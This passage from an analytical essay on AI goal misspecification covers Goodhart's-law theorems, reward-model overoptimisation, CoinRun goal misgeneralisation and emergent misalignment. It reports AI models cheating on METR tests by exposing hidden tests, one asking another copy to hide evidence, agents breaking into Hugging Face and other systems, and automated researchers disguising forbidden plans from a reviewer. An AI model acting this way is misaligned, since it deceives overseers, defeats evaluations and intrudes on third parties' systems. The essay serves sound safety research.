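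The argument isn't specific to machines, and Carlsmith points out that it also applies to humans with slightly different values. Some of his friends would be content with endless repetition of the best experience, or with life in an experience machine. If Yudkowsky is right and one of them became all-powerful, the result would be about as bad as paperclips. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. Their values overlap a great deal, but if they could rearrange the universe, classical utilitarians would fill it with bliss and negative utilitarians would empty it. One could even distrust one's own future self, who might want slightly different things after reading a book or falling in love.

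Carlsmith says nobody has yet defended the convenient hypothesis that people's values would converge if they all thought for long enough. People's selfish wants might level off once they had plenty, leaving room for their concern for others, but he asks why a machine's wants couldn't level off too. He expects that a great many people would create a future far better than one full of paperclips. Anyone who agrees has to accept that small differences in values are not always fatal, and then needs a reason to think that a machine's would be.

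### One hundred units of resources

A small example helps to separate the harmless differences from the fatal ones. Suppose there are 100 units of some resource. Each can go to x, which the designers measure, or to y, which they don't. At the start x has 20 units, y has 50, and 30 lie idle. What people really get is

true value = √x + √y,

so each extra unit of either thing is worth less than the one before. The machine maximises √x. It uses up the idle units first, which helps everybody, and then starts taking units from y. The last column of the table gives the true value if it is ln x + ln y instead and the machine maximises ln x.

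| Stage | x | y | √x + √y | ln x + ln y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, with 30 units idle | 20 | 50 | 11.5 | 6.9 |
| Idle units used up | 50 | 50 | 14.1 | 7.8 |
| Most of y taken | 90 | 10 | 12.6 | 6.8 |
| One unit of y left | 99 | 1 | 10.9 | 4.6 |
| A hundredth of a unit left | 99.99 | 0.01 | 10.1 | 0.0 |
| Nothing left | 100 | 0 | 10 | falls without limit |

The machine does the same thing in both cases, and its own score rises at every step. Square roots suit something people would miss but could live without, such as parks. In that case, people remain better off than at the start until y falls below about 3 units, and they finish with 10 out of a possible 14.1. With logarithms, which suit something indispensable such as air, they lose about another 4.6 each time y shrinks to a hundredth of its previous amount, and no amount of x can make up for losing all of it.

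Now suppose the designers include y but give it only half the weight it should have. A machine that maximises √x + ½√y stops at x = 80 and y = 20, where the true value is 13.4. With logarithms instead of square roots, it stops at about 67 and 33, where the true value is 7.7 out of a possible 7.8. Even if y gets only a tenth of the weight it should have, the machine using logarithms leaves y about 9 units, and the true value is 6.7, slightly below where people started. Getting the weights wrong can therefore be much safer than leaving something out, which supports Grace's objection.

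According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a goal that leaves something out is not unsafe in itself, because the danger also depends on the task, the environment and the actions available. If the machine could reach only the 30 idle units, its indifference to y would do no harm.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with any number of attributes that people care about. More of each is always better, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The designers give a machine a goal that includes only some of the attributes, and the machine pursues that goal as far as it can. The paper proves that if the machine settles on a final state, every attribute the goal leaves out ends at its lowest possible value.

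This becomes a disaster under two conditions. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad (formally, for any number u, the feasible states worth at least u must form a closed and bounded set). Second, at least one neglected attribute must be able to fall low enough. The machine then ends up below any given level of value, whichever method of optimisation it uses. In the example, the logarithms meet the second condition because the harm from losing y has no limit. The square roots don't, because y can't go below zero and people can bear the loss at zero.

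In their own illustration, the harm is fairly mild. A website has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of its community. Its value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to no more than 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. If the designers reward only revenue and engagement, the total could rise to 20, with all four at 5, and would then fall to 14.1, below where it started, as diversity and well-being dropped to zero.

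The theorem also depends on the attributes competing. A paperclip factory that needs workers makes fewer paperclips when they fall ill, so a machine whose goal is only to maximise paperclips may at first protect their health. Health and output begin to compete once the machine can replace the workers.

### Errors that grow with the search

A goal can also mention everything that matters but measure it badly. El-Mhamdi and Hoang study the simplest case,

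measure = true value + error.

Suppose no plan is truly worth more than 1, but one plan in a million has a quirk that makes it score 1,000. Someone who picks the highest-scoring of ten plans will almost certainly get a good one. If they compare ten million plans instead, about ten will have the quirk, and they will almost certainly pick one of those. If quirks are unrelated to quality, that plan will be worth only as much as a typical plan, so searching harder leads to a worse choice.

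The effect of stricter selection depends on how common huge errors are. Suppose the true values of plans are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the chance of a large error shrinks exponentially with its size, and errors average 0.05, the expected true value of the selected plans rises to about 0.95 and stays there however strict the selection. If errors follow a power law, which makes huge ones much more common, the expected true value rises at first but falls back to 0.5 as selection gets stricter, which is no better than picking a plan at random. An average choice is tolerable when hiring staff, but the average way of arranging a galaxy contains no life.

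When a measure's largest errors fall on the worst plans, selecting hard on that measure gives a worse result than picking an average plan. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which extreme errors are most common among terrible plans, even though the measure seems equally trustworthy everywhere because its error averages zero and has the same variance at every true value. As selection gets stricter, the expected true value of the chosen plan falls without limit.

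Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, give names to the possibilities.

| Form of the law | As the measure goes up and up |
|---|---|
| None | The measure stays informative and the true value reaches its maximum |
| Benign | The measure stops being informative, but the true value still reaches its maximum |
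| Weak | The true value stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | The true value falls to its minimum |

They find the benign form when the true value and the error both follow bell curves and the true value varies more than the error. If the true value has a variance of 4, the error has a variance of 1 and the two are unrelated, the expected true value rises by 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8, for each unit increase in the measure. They find the strong form in a case where huge errors are fairly common and tend to accompany low true values. There, the true value falls faster when huge errors are rarer, so the frequency of huge errors does not determine the outcome by itself.

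El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough rule for how strictly to select on a measure whose errors follow a power law. If the measure has a correlation of 0.9 with the true value, which is high by the standards of social science, selecting more strictly than the top half may be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a website that recommends content to a user who grows attached to whatever he has already seen. The measure's only error was to underestimate how strong the attachment would be. Over 100,000 settings of the recommender, the measure and the true score had a correlation of 0.8. Yet the setting that did best on the measure had a true score of 986, when the best available was 56,539. They warn that such a simple model is not compelling evidence about real systems, but it does show that one modest error in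 a measure can make the top-scoring setting far worse than the best one.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) applies these theorems to general-purpose AI. Training never makes a system meet its objective exactly, because the network has limited capacity, the data are a finite sample, and developers stop before they find the best solution. The objective also never captures the developers' intentions exactly. Nobody can work out how the resulting errors are distributed, since that would take a formula for what people want. Maier and colleagues conclude that the strong form is a "plausible default" and that nobody can tell in advance where further optimisation starts to do harm, so developers need a principled limit on it.

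The premises are sound, but the claim about the default doesn't follow from them. If we don't know how the errors are distributed, we should be unsure which form of the law applies. In the exponential case above, errors can be any size and the true value never exceeds 1, yet strict selection does no harm. This contradicts Maier and colleagues' claim that the strong form is avoided only if huge errors are rarer than huge true values, though they acknowledge that the theorems cover only particular families of distributions.

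### How much the designers would have to specify

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about people's wishes a safe goal would have to contain. They consider goals that score only outcomes, not how the machine brings them about. They define a catastrophe as any outcome below a threshold that lies between the results of two machines. The first knows nothing and acts more or less at random. A humanoid robot of this kind falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. The second is superintelligent and maximises an arbitrary score, so it rearranges the world into something nobody wants.

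They prove that a goal which keeps a fully capable machine above the threshold must contain at least

(1/p) × D bits of information

about what the designers want. Here p is the chance that a capable machine could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, taking whichever outcome is easiest. It enters because the designers don't know in advance which good outcomes will be possible, so they have to provide for a great many. D depends on the threshold v and on a level w, which is slightly above what the machine with the arbitrary score achieves on average:

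D = v log₂(v/w) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − w)).

If v is 0.5 and w is 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the goal needs at least 2.3 billion bits.

That is about 290 megabytes, far less than the text that language models learn from, although only some of that text is about what people want. Marklund and colleagues arrive at a prohibitive amount by suggesting that it might take terabytes to specify a single outcome, and that the designers might need millions or billions of outcomes. D itself reaches terabytes only if safe outcomes are almost unimaginably rare, so the theorem is alarming mainly to people who already believe they are.

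The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Human preferences don't work that way, since someone who likes a world with clean rivers will probably like the same world with one more tree. Marklund and colleagues partly relax the assumption by sorting outcomes into clusters and giving everything in a cluster the same value. They argue that the number of bits would still be huge, but their argument assumes that in any given situation the outcomes in a cluster are either all possible or all impossible. If a cluster instead held 3,000 outcomes, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being possible, the chance that at least one was possible would be about 95%, and the factor 1/p would drop from 1,000 to about 1. Real situations presumably fall somewhere between these two cases.

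Their example of a software agent that runs an energy grid is easier to believe than the quantities. The designers reward it for reducing outages and for passing tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. An agent acting at random could hardly get a single change accepted, let alone cause a blackout. The designers could forbid both tricks once they had thought of them, but there is no obvious limit to how many others are possible.

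### Measurements on language models

Researchers have measured over-optimisation in language models. Developers often train a separate network, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then train the language model to score well on it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people so they could check the true score of any answer. They trained other reward models on the gold model's preferences and optimised language models to score well on them.

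The gold score rose and then fell. When they trained with reinforcement learning, it followed

R = d × (α − β ln d),

where d measures how far the language model has moved from its starting point, and α and β depend on the reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, chosen here for illustration, the gain peaks at 1.8 when d is 4.5 and is back to zero when d is 12.2. Whatever the two coefficients are, the formula implies that the whole gain is gone once d is about 2.7 times its value at the peak. Larger language models did better overall but over-optimised by much the same amount. Gao and colleagues also tried a penalty for moving away from the starting point. It raised the score on the imperfect reward model but gave no measurable improvement in the gold score at a given distance.

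Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, describe what others have found since. The same rise and fall appears in training methods that use no separate reward model, and combining several reward models can soften the fall. Their own study asks how much the amount of feedback matters. They find that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of ln M and K),

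where M is the number of comparisons in the feedback and K, which corresponds to d², is how far the developers let the model move. Picking the highest-scoring of 100 answers, for instance, uses a K of about 3.6. Because of the logarithm, feedback is an expensive way to buy safety. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles ln M, which raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. If developers let K grow well beyond ln M, they are optimising for distinctions that the feedback doesn't support.

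Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. Their largest dataset had 300,000 comparisons between answers to 1,000 prompts. The formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation and held for different model sizes and noisy feedback.

Over-optimisation is real, and in these experiments it came on gradually. Researchers with a gold score can see the peak and stop there, but Maier and colleagues think nobody can do this when the true goal is what people want. We learn less from the experiments about how bad the results of extreme optimisation could be, because they concern answers in a chat, where the worst result is a bad answer. The theory behind the newer formula also treats the values of answers as independent draws from a bell curve. An answer the feedback never covered can therefore be expected to have only average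 value, and a machine that relied on such answers would lose its advantage without doing anything terrible.

### What each escape assumes

The theorems that predict disaster assume that a machine has a fixed goal, treats it as complete, and pursues it as far as possible. Each of the usual proposals for avoiding disaster drops one of these assumptions.

Limiting optimisation means keeping the machine from pushing as far as it can. In the example with 100 units, a machine that stopped when it had used the idle ones would leave people with 14.1, the most they could have. Marklund and colleagues prove a similar result, which they call "Goldilocks' Law". However little information about people's wishes the designers can convey, some combination of goal and level of optimisation does better than a machine with no such information. The law doesn't specify that level, and the improvement might be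 tiny. Maier and colleagues would stop training early enough to leave a safety margin, or use networks too small to optimise further. But choosing a margin requires some idea of where the harm begins, which by their own argument nobody has. For chatbots, developers can at least calculate a limit from the rule that K should grow no faster than ln M. Satisficing is another way to limit optimisation, though it has its own troubles.

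A machine that is uncertain about its goal can allow for things the goal leaves out. Suppose it gives a 10% probability to y mattering as much as x, and otherwise believes that y doesn't matter. If it maximises expected value, this has the same effect as giving y a tenth of its proper weight, which was enough to save 9 units in the example with logarithms. The machine would also have a reason to ask the designer about y, because the answer could improve its plan. Marklund and colleagues suggest that machines should keep learning what people want in this way, by asking the designer about outcomes they are unsure of. This helps only if the machine considers that y might matter, since otherwise it gives y no weight. The machine would also have no reason to keep asking if it became wrongly certain about its goal.

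If people correct the machine along the way, its goal is no longer fixed. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a machine's goal to a contract. Economists accept that contracts can seldom cover everything, and some parties deliberately sign an incomplete one and plan to renegotiate when they know more. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular correction can guarantee steady improvement in their model. At each check, people look at the state of the world and reward whatever they would now gain most from increasing. In the example, supervisors who checked after every ten units would stop the machine at 50 and 50. If it could move 80 units between checks, y would be empty by the time they looked.

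The guarantee therefore holds only if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with the time people take to react. A machine that might destroy a great deal of y for a trivial gain in x could do unlimited damage before people first checked on it, so the only safe course would be to switch it off at once.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a machine that must leave unchanged everything its goal doesn't mention. In the example, holding y at 50 happens to give the best result. If y had started at 20 and x at 50, holding y at 20 would have led to an x of 80, and that state is worth 13.4. Combined with regular correction, the restriction leads to the best possible state in their model. But the machine has to know what to leave unchanged, and the list of things people care about is long and partly unknown even to them.

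Correction also works only if the machine allows it. A machine that maximises √x expects less x if its goal is corrected, so by Bostrom's argument about goal preservation it has a reason to prevent the correction if it can. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that people must keep the ability to change the goal, but in their model the machine accepts each new goal.

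## What goals training has produced so far

All of these safeguards work better if training gives the machine roughly the goal its designers intended, but nobody can prove mathematically whether it does. Researchers have therefore trained systems and observed what they pursue, first using small video games and more recently using commercial language models.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent was rewarded only for reaching the coin, which was exactly what the researchers wanted. But in every training level the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still ran competently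 to the far right and generally ignored the coin.

Both goals earned the same reward in training, so the rewards could not favour one over the other. An agent whose goal is the coin earns 10 in each training level. An agent whose goal is only to go right also earns 10, because it runs into the coin at the far right. Going right is probably also easier to learn, since the agent doesn't have to recognise a coin. The rewards differ only when the coin is somewhere else, which happens only after training.

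Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, and they distinguish it from a loss of ability, as when an agent in an unfamiliar level falls into a pit. To tell the two apart, they compare how probable the agent's path would be if it were pursuing some goal with how probable it would be if it were following a rule that aims at nothing. They tried this on sample paths in a small grid. A path that led efficiently to the square where the goal used to be had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, the same as a path to the right square. For a path that wandered after the starting point changed, the probability was 7%.

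Even an agent that is not pursuing coins will pick some up by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, reports that an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13% of the altered levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The difference of 3.63 percentage points may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

It is harder to say what goal the agent had learned instead. It might have been running towards the wall, not simply to the right, so Langosco and colleagues let it run through the wall. It did so all 114 times it got there. But a second part of the network, which estimated how much reward was coming, gave its highest estimates when the agent was touching the wall. The presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The two parts had learned different wrong goals, moving right and reaching the wall, which fits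 badly with the idea of a machine with one utility function. Langosco and colleagues also say that their work doesn't demonstrate a learned optimiser of the kind Hubinger described, and a network can run to the right without comparing plans.

Another of their games comes closer to the paperclip story. The agent moves through a maze of keys and locked chests. Opening a chest earns a reward and uses up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, even though it needed only three keys in a maze with six keys and three chests, for example. It had come to treat keys as something close to a final goal, although the designers thought of them as a means of opening chests.

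Occasionally the agent spent the rest of the game trying to collect the small pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it already had. This resembles Yudkowsky's smiley faces, since whatever in the network responded to keys also responded to something that was not a key. The resemblance is very small, because the agent could not make more pictures.

### How the researchers repaired it

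The CoinRun fault was easy to repair. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, agents became much better at going for the coin. In 100,000 levels, that makes 2,000 in which an agent that only runs right may miss its reward, so training then favours the intended goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins spread over only the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere.

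Other wrong goals were harder to correct. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese in a maze. They first put the cheese in the top right corner every time, and the agent learned to go to the corner. They then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner. The agent still relied partly on location until that region was quite large, even though the corner no longer reliably showed where the cheese was.

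Both repairs required somebody to notice which two things had occurred together in training and then separate them. This is simple with a coin and a wall, but a great many things occur together in a language model's training, and nobody has a list of them.

### Small lessons with broad effects

Developers often fine-tune a finished language model, which means training it a little further on a narrow set of examples. This can change the model's behaviour well beyond the subject of those examples. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) recounts a 2025 finding by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model on programs with security holes. The model began to give harmful or hostile answers to open-ended questions about power, harm and society. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It differs from a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to ignore its safety training,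 because a model with emergent misalignment may still refuse a directly harmful request.

Later researchers got the same effect by training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports, and they found it in three families of models, Qwen, Llama and Gemma. A single "rank-1 adapter" is enough to produce it. The adapter changes one of the network's tables of numbers by adding a correction built from two lists. If the table has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while the two lists hold 8,192 between them.

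Anthropic reported in November 2025 that models which had learned to cheat on coding tasks also misbehaved in other settings. This result probably matters more for the paperclip story than the fine-tuning experiments do, because developers don't normally train a model on bad medical advice, but any of them might reward cheating by mistake.

These models' behaviour is too patchy to support the claim that they have acquired an evil goal. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the misbehaviour as broad but uneven, with a model answering some questions much worse than others. They could partly predict which questions these would be from the model's internal activity before the narrow training. They also found that the training examples and the test questions shifted this activity in moderately to highly similar ways.

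The narrow training therefore seems to draw on something the model had already learned. One plausible explanation is that human writing contains many careless or malicious characters, and the examples push the model towards acting like one of them instead of teaching it a single bad habit. If so, the result is unintended but quite human, since hardly any fictional villains, however cruel, want to fill the universe with one kind of object.

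Zhang and colleagues also looked for a way to teach the narrow task without the broad damage. They varied the learning schedule and found no strong case in which a model learned the task equally well and behaved better elsewhere. Other researchers are studying a more direct remedy, which penalises the model during fine-tuning for moving away from its original answers. This may help when developers know their examples are bad, but in that case they would probably not use those examples.

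### Models that go after the score

Most developers worry more about reward hacking, because it arises without anyone setting it up. In June, METR (2026), which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, described its attempt to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR gives a model software tasks that would take a skilled person different amounts of time, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. It defines cheating as trying to score better by exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one case GPT-5.6 Sol put code in its early submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software.

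The cheating made the measurement almost meaningless. Suppose that on ten tasks of forty hours each, a model honestly solves four, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40% if the cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 67% (four out of six) if the tester discards the four tasks it cheated on. At 40%, the model's limit seems to lie below forty hours. METR's own figures varied much more widely than the rates in this example.

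| Treatment of cheating | Estimated length of task | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can measure |

METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It adds that how often a model cheats may depend partly on the wording of the tasks and prompts.

OpenAI also told METR of incidents from its own use of the model, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR still found it reassuring that the misbehaviour was fairly overt and that OpenAI had caught it, since this suggests that OpenAI would also catch something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to hide its misbehaviour.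 This reasoning is sensible but awkward, since both cheating and its absence can be grounds for concern. METR says that distinguishing a model that behaves better from one that hides its misbehaviour would take deep access to a company's internal systems. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, although METR says this did not change its conclusions.

In August, METR investigated OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how a test scored them, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) also describes their efforts as directed at the scorer.

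Anthropic reached a related conclusion about four incidents in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems during security tests. It blamed recklessness (a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task) and biased reasoning (reading the evidence in whatever way let the model continue). It found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task. In some cases the models tried to stop. When Anthropic later replayed the most serious incident, the model stopped once it had unambiguous evidence that the systems were real, whereas a paperclip maximiser would have carried on.

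Anthropic was at first more lenient because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It now says it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about a model's beliefs from its statements about them. The same caution applies to goals. A model's explanation of its behaviour is useful evidence, but researchers also have to change the circumstances and see whether the behaviour changes, as they did with the CoinRun wall.

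### Which of the two faults is it?

Langosco and colleagues distinguish a wrongly specified goal from a wrongly learned one by how a misbehaving system scores on its designers' measure. It scores well if the designers rewarded the wrong thing and badly if it learned the wrong goal. The CoinRun agent missed the coin and got no reward, so it had learned the wrong goal. A model that passes a set of tests by cheating gets full marks, which suggests that its designers rewarded the wrong thing.

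But a score on a new test isn't the reward from training. If GPT-5.6 Sol's training often rewarded passing tests by any method, then it learned what its developers rewarded, and they should fix the reward. If its training punished cheating whenever somebody noticed, it may have learned to cheat where it expects nobody to notice, which is harder to fix by adjusting the reward. Outsiders can't distinguish these cases without seeing the training, and even insiders may struggle. Anthropic searched its training data for the source of its models' biased reasoning and could not find a single root cause. It did find that the rate didn't rise during reinforcement learning, so the training tasks do not seem to have directly encouraged it.

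The Anthropic incidents resemble Bostrom's scenario more than Yudkowsky's. The models pursued a goal that people had given them and disregarded harm that the instructions hadn't mentioned, so explaining their behaviour doesn't require a theory of strange learned goals. Unlike Bostrom's maximiser, they acted on a small scale and could still change course.

### Evidence that training mostly works

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases and found none as severe. Most of those transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to do such a thing, so the result should not be taken as a rate, but it does suggest that such incidents are not routine.

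Newer models also seem to behave better. In Anthropic's imitation of the most serious incident, two later models took harmful actions substantially less often than the original had, but still at rates Anthropic found concerning. Adding more training tasks that taught good conduct reduced biased reasoning. In September, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reported that the new model had the best scores so far on an automated audit of thousands of simulated situations and was much less likely than recent models to overstep its limits. Anthropic built both the model and the audit, and it acknowledges that its testing still has limits.

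Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports this rating with several separate claims, including that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely, that the models probably lack strong abilities to act in secret, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. Because the rating also depends on abilities and safeguards, it is not a direct judgement about goals.

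To see why this matters, suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal, a 10% chance that it could act on the goal in secret if it had one, and a 10% chance that the safeguards would then fail. The risk is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%.

Someone who thought a model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of having such a goal, and would certainly succeed if it did, would reach the same figure. A low rating is therefore compatible with considerable doubt about the model's goals. To the extent that the rating is low because the model's abilities are weak, it would not apply to a superintelligence.

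### Repairing ten faults

The best evidence that developers can correct bad behaviour comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They chose ten faults, including deception, power seeking, reward hacking and flattery, and set AI agents to find training methods that would reduce them. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and repaired much smaller open models, most with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each method was limited to about half an hour of training on a single processor and could not simply copy a stronger model's behaviour.

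Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between a model's original score b and a perfect score of 1 a method closed. If the new score is s, the share is

(s − b) / (1 − b).

A model that goes from 0.40 to 0.91 has closed 0.51 / 0.60, or 85%, of the gap. For each fault, the agents worked on three to five tests at once and tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is the nth root of the product of n shares. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third would average 60% but have a geometric mean of zero, so the agents could not succeed by neglecting a test.

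The agents made progress on all ten faults. On deception, Anthropic reports that the best automated method closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the best idea from experienced human researchers. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a fair comparison, because the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results, while the agents could pick the best of about 150 attempts.

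More importantly, for all ten faults, the leading methods also helped on a test the agents had never seen. Nearly all the improvements also appeared in open-ended conversations with another AI that tried to provoke the fault, and the methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents worked on only one test, the improvement did not carry over. Much as in CoinRun, a system learns the intended behaviour more reliably when training includes situations that distinguish it from the alternatives.

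All ten repairs lowered the models' scores at following precise instructions, five of them by about 10 to 12 points. Chen and colleagues' check for lost ability allowed these drops because it used too few test questions to rule out any smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

They then tried something closer to the hard case, in which a weaker model trains a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had missed most of its usual training in good conduct. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet brought the model's score on a behavioural audit to 65%, using only about 2,400 training examples. The version Anthropic released scored 72%. But this time the audit was the target rather than a separate check, so Goodhart's law gives reason to expect that the real improvement is somewhat smaller than the score suggests.

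The automated researchers also sometimes cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of their 1,601 methods. In 26 cases, an agent reran the same method hoping for a luckier score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In eight, an agent tried to get a forbidden plan past the reviewer by disguising it. None of this affected the reported results, and the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection. An agent that cared more about its score might be better at inflating its results and avoiding detection.

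These results count against the view that a bad tendency, once learned, is more or less permanent, but they don't cover the tendencies Yudkowsky fears most. Each fault already had a name and a way to measure it. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements would survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, and they point out that some faults may have no test yet because they are new, rare, or too slight in a weak model.

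### Recognisable goals and alien ones

In nearly all these cases, something in training explains what the system pursued. The CoinRun agent ran right because the coin was always on the right. Collecting keys helped an agent open chests, and passing a test usually earns a reward. These cases support the claim that a system can come to pursue something that merely accompanied reward, even when the reward was correct, as in CoinRun. They are not evidence that such a goal will lead to a universe of worthless shapes.

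The CoinRun result counts slightly against the idea that training produces a "randomly rolled" goal. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents several times from different random starting points, and the agents learned the same wrong goal each time. A person who looked at the training levels could have guessed that goal.

There are two reasons not to make too much of this. One is that researchers can only find the goals they think of. Langosco and colleagues proposed that the agent wanted to go right, and then tested that against the wall. If a researcher compares only coins, walls and the right-hand side, one of them will always come out as the most probable goal, even if the agent wants something for which nobody has a word. The other reason is that today's systems have few opportunities to be strange. On Yudkowsky's account, a machine with an odd goal might look ordinary until it could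 make the equivalent of sucralose. Suppose that, if he is right, there is a 90% chance that today's models would show only recognisable faults, and that if he is wrong the chance is 99%. Someone who began at 50% should move to

0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99) ≈ 48%.

The numbers are only an illustration, but the lack of squiggles so far is weak evidence that they won't appear later. By the same reasoning, ordinary cheating is hardly evidence that squiggles are coming.

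Recognisable goals are not necessarily safe either, because a very capable machine whose only goal was a high score would have the same reason as AIXI to take control of the score.

A different kind of result would support the stronger claim. Researchers could give a capable model plenty of resources in many unrelated simulated worlds, with no task and no score. If it kept making the same useless thing in all of them, made more of it whenever it had more resources, and gave up reward to do so, its instructions and score would not explain the behaviour. The researchers would then have to rule out more ordinary explanations, such as the model copying its own recent actions or acting out a story about a rogue AI. The evidence would be stronger still if models trained in the same way from different starting points each settled on a different useless thing, because that would suggest that nobody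 had chosen the goal.

It would be a good result if a model that could easily take control of its own scorer, and thought nobody was watching, kept doing what its designers intended through a long series of new situations. This is hard to test because capable models often work out that they are being tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment, and in Anthropic's re-creation of the most serious incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after writing that the environment was simulated. They were right, so the test couldn't show what they would have done in a real environment.

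Real incidents avoid that problem, but they lack experimental controls. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, preferably with independent researchers, to find out what motives led to them and how training produced those motives.
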